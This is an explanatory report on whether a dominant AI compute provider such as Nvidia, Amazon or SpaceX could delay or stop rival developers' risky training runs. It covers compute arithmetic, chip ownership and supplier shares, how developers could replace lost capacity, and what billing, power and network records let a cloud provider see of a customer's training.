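# Whether a dominant compute provider can restrain rival AI developers' risky training

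## What would it mean for a compute provider to restrain a rival?

Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to train and run their models. It comes from specialised chips, which data centres house by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Few developers of the most capable models own all the chips they use. Developers buy chips from suppliers such as Nvidia, rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon or Microsoft, or do both. Chip suppliers and cloud providers are both compute providers. Some of the largest providers also develop models, so a developer may rent the chips for its next model from a competitor.

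People who worry about AI safety have seen that dependence as a possible way to limit dangerous training. A provider in a strong enough position might withhold compute, or attach conditions to it, when it thinks a customer's training is dangerous. Restraint here means any action by a provider that makes a developer delay, change or abandon a training run for the sake of safety. A training run is the computation that produces a model or improves one. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it uses the same kinds of chip.

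### Why training needs compute

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights according to the results.

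Researchers measure the work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, the text-reading stage takes about six operations per weight per fragment. For a network of 400 billion weights and a training set of 15 trillion fragments, that is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large run. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month and 10,000 take more than nine months, so a developer that loses most of its chips can still finish, but much later.

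Developers pay for compute because more of it has, fairly predictably, meant better models. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had committed about $895.4 billion by the end of September 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

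Algorithms keep improving, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that developers respond to such savings by training bigger models, so no one at the frontier ever has enough compute. This is a good reason to think compute still matters, but a weaker reason to think that limiting it could keep a developer below some fixed level of capability. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stopped advancing, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress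 to slow during a real pause, since research on algorithms itself uses a lot of compute, though he adds that AI systems doing the research could speed it up. On these numbers, denying a developer compute would delay it but not hold it back permanently.

### Who supplies whom

Compute reaches developers through several layers of firms, described in an OECD survey of competition in the sector. Chip designers, of which Nvidia is by far the largest, develop the processors, and manufacturers fabricate them. Fabrication is the most concentrated stage. IAPS estimates that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. Data-centre operators install the chips with power, cooling and networking, and cloud providers, often the same firms, sell developers access to them. Unlike a chip supplier,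 which gives up its product when it sells it, a cloud provider keeps the machines and continues to run them for the customer.

The OECD found that many of these layers have only a few suppliers, and that a growing number of firms operate in several layers. Google designs AI chips, rents them out through its cloud and trains the Gemini models. Amazon and Microsoft also own clouds, design chips and train models. Nvidia has invested in developers that buy its chips, including OpenAI. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, treats this as a conflict of interest because Nvidia could favour the customers it partly owns. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that Musk's SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic while training its own model, Grok-5.

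Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the big cloud providers compete with it and might favor their own models in pricing or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning is about commerce rather than safety, but a provider that wanted to restrain a rival's risky training would have to use the same control over pricing and access.

### What counts as risky training

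No statute defines "risky training", and people use the phrase for different dangers. Often they mean what the finished model could do. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) name disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons, and expect more capable models to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. Others mean loss of control, where an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and people cannot stop it. Carlsmith takes seriously the worst version of this, the death or disempowerment of all of humanity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists both misuse and loss of control among the reasons to slow down.

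In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can inspect what the model is doing, what protections it builds against misuse and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the same training run could be reckless at one company and tolerable at another, so a provider would have to judge its customer's conduct as well as the size of the run.

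There is no agreed test for what is too risky. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's prospectus describes deciding that a model is safe enough to release as a judgement call, and does not guarantee that the company will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei was still asking for compulsory testing like that required for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. By November, IBTimes UK reports, Democrats in the US Congress were planning to pursue legislation on independent testing the following January. Most of this argument concerns release, when there is a finished model to examine, whereas anyone who wants to stop a training run has to decide earlier, on less evidence.

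Without a direct test for risky training, lawmakers use size as a proxy. They set compute thresholds, which are numbers of FLOP above which a training run falls under a rule. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer must evaluate the model and reduce the risks. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier AI, passed later that year, uses the same figure. Crossing either threshold creates duties to assess, document or report, but does not make the training unlawful.

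A compute threshold is easy to apply because operations are easy to count, and it exempts the great majority of developers. But it is a rough measure of danger. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concede in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that some narrow models are dangerous at low compute. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. With the compute needed for a given ability halving every eight months, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to produce needs only 10²⁵ a little over two years later. A provider that adopted one of these thresholds as its own rule could use it to choose which customers to question, but would need more information to decide which to stop.

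### Three uses of a lead

A firm with more compute than its competitors can use its lead for safety in different ways that are easy to confuse. It can slow its own training and still stay ahead. It can keep supplying other developers on conditions, such as testing a model before scaling it up. Or it can refuse to supply them.

Carlsmith's distinction between individual and collective restraint helps to separate these. Individual restraint is what one actor can do without anyone else's agreement. Carlsmith considers slowing down while still ahead, which he calls "burning a lead", and dropping out of the race and falling behind. This kind of restraint doesn't do much to limit other developers. A lead lasts only so long, and the developers who stay in the race keep creating the risk that the cautious one wanted to avoid. Under collective restraint, several actors slow down because of their interactions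 with each other or with an outside party, typically a government.

Conditions on access and outright denial belong on the collective side, since they slow another developer's work. Only these two options depend on being a compute provider. A firm can burn its lead by slowing its own work even if it has no customers, so that option falls outside this question. The options also conflict in one respect, because a cloud provider gains leverage over a rival by renting it machines the provider could have used itself, and so gives up part of the lead it could have burned.

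The case for outside pressure starts with what AI developers say about their own position. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledge that no company can risk slowing down alone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's own plan, which begins with a step each company can take by itself, giving outside evaluators permanent access to its work. Companies in democracies would then coordinate with each other, and finally governments would do the same.

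How much force a provider would need depends partly on whether this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that AI has to be like that, and gives an example with two countries and invented numbers. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if you rush and build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You have reason to rush if your competitor will, but if it will wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and you may well prefer to wait too. Both racing and waiting are then stable, and each player needs assurance that the other will wait. Carlsmith points out that a player who thinks the risk is imaginary will race regardless. Still, if developers are mostly in the position he describes, a provider that supplied several of them could do some good by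 holding them all to the same terms, but it would need to be able to stop the training run of a developer that would race regardless. A provider with one large customer would slow that customer without slowing other developers.

Denying a rival compute for safety reasons also looks the same from outside as foreclosure, the competition lawyers' term for refusing a competitor an input in order to weaken it. Both do the same damage to the customer. They differ in purpose, which is hard to prove.

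### From governments to a single firm

The idea of using compute to restrain AI development comes from research on what governments might do. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, owners can physically keep people off their chips, the chips and their operations can be counted, and few firms make the chips. One mechanism they discuss is "preventing risky training runs via multiparty control", in which a very large run would need the consent of several parties. They also list concentration of power among the main dangers of governing compute.

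A month later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies help enforce rules set by the government. Banks already do this when they check customers' identities and help block illicit payments, as do airlines when they deny boarding under rules they did not write. A cloud company could, for instance, withhold compute for a training run above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. One short paragraph goes further and suggests that providers could write safety requirements into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. The paper leaves a detailed treatment of competition law to others.

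A provider acting alone would write the rule, decide whether a customer had broken it and impose the penalty, possibly on a competitor. Carlsmith finds domestic regulation attractive largely because the regulator, unlike a provider with its own models, is not itself competing to develop AI. Musk already reserved a right to "reclaim the compute" from Anthropic in May 2026, according to *Elon Musk, Kingmaker* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In November he said he would end the contracts if Anthropic did something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*.

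For a threat like that to restrain a developer, several conditions have to hold at the same time:

- The provider's share of the market, and of the developer's own supply, is large enough that the developer cannot soon replace what it loses.
- The provider can see enough to know that a training run is under way and to have grounds for thinking it dangerous.
- It has a lever that works before the run is over, whether a contract term, a shipment it can hold back or control of the machines.
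- It has a motive to give up the revenue, and the motive is safety.
- Contract law and competition law permit the refusal.
- Its position lasts long enough to matter, even though customers and competitors will try to get around it.

To restrain a rival, a provider may have to meet several conditions at once, and improving on one can make another worse. A larger market share gives a refusal more force but also draws scrutiny from competition authorities. A provider that trains frontier models itself is better placed than most to recognise a dangerous run, but it also stands to gain more than most from stopping a rival's. Threatening to refuse service also gives customers a reason to sign their next contract with another provider.

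## Does any one supplier hold enough compute for a refusal to matter?

Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power, but other firms own the ones it has sold. Google, the largest owner, holds about a quarter of the world's total. A provider with a smaller share could still hurt a particular developer by refusing to supply it. Amazon owns roughly an eighth, but at the end of 2025 it probably supplied at least half of the compute Anthropic used.

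### Who designs the chips and who owns them

Chips differ too much for a simple count to be useful, so the research institute Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents in its dataset *AI Chip Owners*. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. The conversion is approximate because real performance varies with the task and the software. By this measure, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*.

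Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 65 per cent of the total. Google's TPUs come to nearly 4 million H100-equivalents. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, but each has about two-thirds of an H100's computing power, so together they add a little under a million. Google and Amazon have mostly kept these chips in their own data centres, to use or rent out, so a developer that wants to buy chips outright depends on Nvidia more than these percentages suggest.

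Ownership is less concentrated. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, though Epoch AI's newsletter put the share at about two-thirds. The estimates below for Google and China come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and those for the other four large American owners come from a repost of Epoch's figures on longform.social. The SpaceX figure is Epoch's estimate for the company's two Colossus data centres near Memphis.

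| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Approximate share | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | Its own TPUs, some Nvidia |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12% | Nvidia and its own Trainium |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |
| All Chinese firms | just over 1 million | 5% | Huawei and Nvidia |
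| SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% | Nvidia |

Much of this capacity is not for rent. Meta has no cloud division, and Google's finance chief has said only about half of the company's AI compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half served businesses using Google's own Gemini models.

SpaceX has grown quickly since then. By mid-2026 the Colossus sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which would be about 4 per cent of the world total if that total had kept growing at its earlier pace. SpaceX reports its capacity as electrical power. It had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026 and expected 2.5 to 3 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results as reported in Keith's *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (2026). On the earnings call, Musk said he would be surprised if SpaceX brought less than 13 gigawatts online by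 the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026).

That target may be out of reach. In *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026), the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown estimates that a gigawatt costs $30 billion to $50 billion and thinks it would be very hard to find the land, power and chips for ten of them in a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, estimates that the plan would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone. SpaceX had $51 billion of net cash at the end of September.

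Suppose SpaceX reaches 13 gigawatts anyway. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so at the same ratio SpaceX would have about 12 million. But Epoch AI finds that the amount of new AI compute added each quarter doubles every nine months. If the world total grew as fast, it would reach about 127 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and SpaceX would own a little under 10 per cent of it. If SpaceX's newer chips did twice as much work per gigawatt, its share would be nearer 20 per cent, still less than Google's share now.

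### Where the main developers get their compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic's true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.72 million.

OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, and nearly all of its compute runs on Nvidia chips. Microsoft is its largest supplier. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. But cost of revenue is mostly the cost of serving customers, so this figure is better evidence about inference than about training.

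Anthropic uses a wider range of chips, but at the end of 2025 much of its compute was at two Amazon sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held Trainium chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. The second site, in Mississippi, held the equivalent of about 200,000 more, probably also for Anthropic. Together they supplied 500,000 to 700,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips from Amazon, and most of the remaining compute came from Google.

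SpaceX became a supplier in May 2026, when Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Project Rainier grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year. Adding both to the December 2025 figure gives Anthropic roughly 1.7 million by mid-2026, with about a sixth from SpaceX, or less if Anthropic also added compute elsewhere. SpaceX's share has probably risen since. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the contracted capacity in December 2026, when the monthly payments will be about two and a half times those agreed in May. If capacity grows in proportion to the payments and Anthropic adds nothing else, SpaceX will then supply about a third of Anthropic's compute.

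Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's own AI division work mainly on machines that their parent companies own, so no cloud provider could take away most of their compute. Google rents some compute, including 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026, but those equal only about 6 per cent of the compute it owned at the end of 2025.

These companies differ much more in how far they depend on Nvidia, whose chips provide about a quarter of Google's compute, four-fifths of Meta's and all of Colossus's. SpaceX will also use only Nvidia chips for its expansion, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* (2026). A plan to make SpaceX the restraining provider therefore depends on Nvidia continuing to sell to it.

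### New chips and running chips

If a chip supplier such as Nvidia stops selling to a developer, the developer can't buy more chips from it but can keep running the ones it already has. A cloud provider can withdraw compute that the developer is already using, once the contract's notice period ends.

Nvidia's control over OpenAI and Anthropic is also indirect, because they mostly rent Nvidia chips that other companies bought. To keep new chips from either developer, Nvidia would have to persuade Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX and others not to rent them to that developer. These are the buyers Nvidia most needs, since its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

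If a cloud provider withdraws 30 per cent of the compute a developer has set aside for a 90-day training run, the remaining chips do 70 per cent as much work each day. The run then takes 90/0.7, or about 129 days, a delay of 39 days. If the developer can replace the lost compute with compute it was using for inference, the run still takes 90 days.

Developers can make up for lost research compute by diverting capacity from inference. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research, including training, in 2025. A developer with that split could replace 30 per cent of its research compute by giving up 30 per cent of its inference capacity. It would have to turn customers away or serve them more slowly, so the refusal would reduce its revenue instead of delaying the training run. It could also postpone other experiments to free compute for the run. Epoch estimates that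 experiments, not final training runs, took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A developer could therefore protect a high-priority run from quite a large cut in compute.

Moving capacity isn't always possible, though. The chips in a large run constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so spare chips scattered over several sites may be of little use. Software tuned for Trainium also needs work before it runs well on Nvidia chips. And if a provider that supplies 30 per cent of a developer's compute withdraws the site hosting a run, the developer loses all the compute for that run until it can restart from a saved copy elsewhere. This makes Anthropic's reliance on a few large campuses more serious than its overall mix of suppliers suggests.

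Some inference capacity may also be beyond a developer's control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude to their own cloud customers, and Anthropic may be unable to reassign the machines they use for this. Epoch estimated that these machines made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, based on an estimate that such sales brought in 20 to 25 per cent of inference revenue. But sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds came to 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue that year, according to a draft prospectus described in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If so, the machines may have made up closer to 20 per cent of its compute.

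In Illustration 2, a chip supplier refuses to sell to a developer, which can get no new chips elsewhere. The world's total stock of compute doubles every nine months. The developer keeps the chips it has, so its share of that stock falls to half its original level after nine months and to a quarter after eighteen. After *t* months, its share is the original share multiplied by 2^(−*t*/9).

The nine-month figure is only for additions to the stock, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. Epoch estimates that chips usually go into service between six weeks and six months after the supplier books the sale, so deliveries already on their way would keep adding to the developer's capacity for a while after the refusal.

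A chip supplier's refusal would do almost nothing to stop a dangerous run planned for next month, because the developer could still complete a 90-day run in 90 days on the chips it already has. The refusal would do more commercial harm, because the developer couldn't scale up and would fall behind its competitors. A run four times as large would take 360 days on the same chips, and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The effect on safety would be smaller, because if algorithms improve as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, the developer could still train a better model next year without more chips.

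### What a developer could use instead

The effect of a refusal also depends on the replacement share, the fraction of the withdrawn compute that a developer can obtain elsewhere in time to matter. In the first illustration, a developer that immediately replaces half of its lost compute has 85% of its original supply and finishes in about 106 days (90/0.85), so the delay falls from 39 days to 16.

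A developer that lost a supplier would most obviously turn to other cloud providers. The five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, which leaves more than 10 million H100-equivalents for other work. If Anthropic had lost 30 per cent of its compute at the end of 2025, it would have needed about 360,000 H100-equivalents to replace it, less than 4 per cent of what the five developers weren't using. But the owners already use much of this capacity themselves, for example to choose which posts and advertisements to show people on Meta's sites. A developer would have to outbid existing users, and Hargreaves Lansdown expects rents to keep rising.

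A developer can take over machines that are already running within weeks if their owner is willing to give them up. Anthropic made an agreement with SpaceX in May 2026, and in the quarter ending in June SpaceX earned about $1.52 billion from a single AI customer, which The Decoder thinks was probably Anthropic. Capacity that a provider still has to install takes longer. Meta signed a large contract with CoreWeave in September 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that Meta was using at most about a third of what it had ordered in the first quarter of 2026. CoreWeave has said that installation alone used to take about three months after delivery, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

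From early 2027 either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice. That is long enough for Anthropic to take over machines that are already running, if another owner will release them, but probably too short to wait for a new data centre. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it has spread its compute over several providers. He also warns that contracted capacity may lack power or permits.

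Google's and Amazon's chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's, and Anthropic already trains on both, but large blocks of new capacity take a long time to arrive. Anthropic has announced up to 5 gigawatts of additional Amazon capacity under a ten-year agreement. About 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs are due between 2027 and 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity that will arrive from 2028 to 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If a provider refused to supply Anthropic in 2027, the refusal could harm it before most of this capacity is running.

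OpenAI is further behind than Anthropic in moving away from Nvidia. It has announced 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD and about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, alongside at least 10 more gigawatts from Nvidia. It signed the AMD deal in late 2025, and Epoch assumes that none of the alternatives had reached a significant scale by the end of that year. OpenAI would also have to adapt its software before it could train on them. In the short run, Google's and Amazon's chips could replace a good part of the Nvidia compute Anthropic would lose, but little of what OpenAI would lose.

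A developer could also build its own data centres. Before it became SpaceX's AI division, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute, and its record shows roughly how fast a developer can build. The first 100,000 GPUs of Colossus 1 were running in September 2024 and the second 100,000 by February 2025. In Colossus 2, the first 110,000 were running by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. So a very fast builder that already has a site can add about 100,000 GPUs every five or six months, and a developer starting without land or power would need longer.

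Apollo and Blackstone have been raising about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in several states, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The arrangement would make Anthropic less dependent on cloud providers, but it would still depend on Google for the chips. Similarly, a developer that ran Nvidia chips in its own data centres would not need Microsoft or SpaceX to host them, but it would depend more directly on Nvidia.

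Chinese supply would do little for an American developer. All Chinese firms together own slightly more than a million H100-equivalents, which is less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Chinese supply matters more to a Chinese developer. After American export controls tightened and official sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China paused, Huawei became the country's leading source of new AI computing power within about a year, according to Epoch AI. That comparison uses specifications on paper, which may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

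Chinese buyers have other sources too. Grunewald and Fist, whose research Epoch cites, estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, and Chinese firms can also rent compute abroad. Yet China's share of the world's compute has fallen over time. The controls left Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have had but did not stop them from training. Those controls had a government behind them, so an American supplier acting alone could expect to achieve less.

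### Over whom is any provider dominant?

No firm can restrain every leading developer. Nvidia comes closest, since OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX could not replace its chips for a year or more. But it has little leverage over Google, which could carry on with TPUs, and only partial leverage over Anthropic. Nvidia could withhold only new chips, so a refusal would take many months to have much effect, and for developers that rent their compute it would work only if the cloud providers cooperated. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google, so developers couldn't get around a refusal by TSMC by switching from one design to the other, though it could also withhold only new chips.

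A cloud provider can act fast enough to affect a training run that is under way, but only if the developer is its customer, and other developers could carry on. Amazon could probably stall a large Anthropic run by withdrawing Project Rainier, and Anthropic would need months to replace that much capacity. Microsoft may be in a similar position with OpenAI, although the evidence about OpenAI's training compute is thinner.

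SpaceX's hold over Anthropic is weaker for now. It supplies a sixth to a third of Anthropic's compute, so a refusal could delay Anthropic's training by weeks. Anthropic could shorten or avoid that delay by cutting inference. SpaceX has almost no hold over Google and, as far as public contracts show, none over OpenAI.

This could change if Anthropic rents much more from SpaceX. Musk said in November 2026 that Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK, though Anthropic has announced no such agreement. That is more than the roughly 8.5 gigawatts of additional capacity that Anthropic has announced from Amazon and Google together. SpaceX could then become Anthropic's largest supplier, with the kind of hold over it that Amazon has now.

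## What can a provider see of a customer's training?

A cloud provider can work out how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and it can often tell whether they are training a model. It normally can't see the code, the training data or what the finished model can do. Heim and colleagues describe which records providers hold, drawing on published privacy policies and on interviews with commercial providers in 2023 and 2024.

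| Record | Does the provider already collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power and network use of the whole cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by slowing its own work |
| Activity and memory use of each chip | Some providers do | Partly, probably by slowing its own work |
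| Code, data and training settings | No | Does not arise |

A chip supplier has less information about its customers' training. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders, distributors and resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). It may not know which developer ends up using a chip. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. This could expose a smuggled chip, but it would not show what the chip was computing.

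### Who the customer is

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes bank-style identity checks on anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model. The provider would collect the customer's company registration documents, the names of its directors and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these against government registries and sanctions lists, ask what the compute is for, and watch for use that doesn't fit the answer.

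A know-your-customer check is most useful against a buyer hiding behind a shell company. It adds little when the customer is OpenAI or Anthropic, because a provider negotiating a contract worth billions already knows who it is dealing with.

Egan and Heim concede that the customer's stated purpose is harder to check. Avellar and Grunewald consider comparing it with the customer's line of business, so a biology laboratory using an unusual amount of compute would attract questions. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because a sophisticated buyer can set up or acquire a company with a plausible business. The comparison is nearly useless for a frontier developer because its business is training AI models, and it can truthfully give that as its purpose whether or not the run is safe.

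### How much computation the customer buys

Cloud providers bill for chips by the hour, so they already hold most of what they need to estimate the size of a training run. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The formula is:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

A chip's peak is the most computation it can do per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the work achieves, and it is below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) and achieves 40 per cent utilisation. The total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × (7.776 × 10⁶) × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about three times the threshold in California's law.

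The provider knows exactly which chips a customer rented and for how long, but may have to guess their utilisation. At 30 per cent utilisation, the same rental comes to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 50 per cent to 3.9 × 10²⁶. The chips' peak speed is also uncertain, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and the provider may not know which the customer is using. Counters on the chips can narrow the range if the provider has access to them. An error of this size matters much more when a rental is close to a threshold than when it is ten times the threshold.

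The provider is less certain how the customer divides the computation. The customer could train one large model, train several small ones or serve users, so the total is only an upper limit on the size of any single run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, because developers keep refining their designs. On that estimate, a customer that rents 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP might use 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁶ for the final run, which could fall on either side of a 10²⁶ threshold.

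Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold. The customer in the example performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the first warning would come about two weeks into training, and the customer would reach the threshold after about four.

The provider can get an earlier clue from the order itself. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer that asks for tens of thousands of chips joined by very fast connections is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. Orders of that size usually go through a sales team, so the provider learns of them before it hands over the machines.

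### Power and network traffic

Once the machines are running, the provider can also measure the electricity they use. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results, then resume. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on data-centre power supplies, reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 per cent within milliseconds at such a pause. When one run occupies most of a large cluster, these swings add up and can threaten the grid's stability.

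Data-centre operators therefore have good reason to eliminate these power swings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that smooths the load by drawing extra power on the chips. The pulses from training disappeared while it was running, so a steady power draw doesn't prove that a customer isn't training. The *EasyRider* design instead smooths the power at each rack of machines, which keeps the swings from reaching the grid, but a provider measuring inside the rack could still detect them.

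A whole building's electricity use is a rougher guide because it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Network traffic is more informative. Providers commonly record which machines exchange data, when and how much, to find faults. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tried using such records to follow training on a working platform whose customers kept their job details private. Its software first groups the machines that communicate with each other, since chips exchange data only with others in the same job.

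It then examines the size and timing of the messages. Chips that hold successive layers of a model send each other messages of constant size. Chips that hold copies of the same layers exchange much more data, in messages of varying size, at the end of each training step. The software used one minute of records to identify, with 100 per cent accuracy, the jobs and how each customer had split its model across chips. It also reconstructed the timing of the training to within 0.3 per cent.

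The test showed that a provider can find out which chips are working on the same job, and how quickly that job is progressing, without opening any customer data. It left open whether the software could distinguish training from inference, because this platform existed to run training jobs.

How much a provider learns about a customer's training depends on what it rents out. *L4* (2025) describes a managed platform on which the provider's software prepares the machines, loads the customer's data and model, and produces a report when a job fails. A developer that rents whole machines and installs its own software reveals much less to the provider.

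### Telling training from other work

Researchers have also trained programs to classify a customer's work from records like these. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. They caution that researchers in such studies generated most of the examples themselves, on few types of hardware. They also think a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

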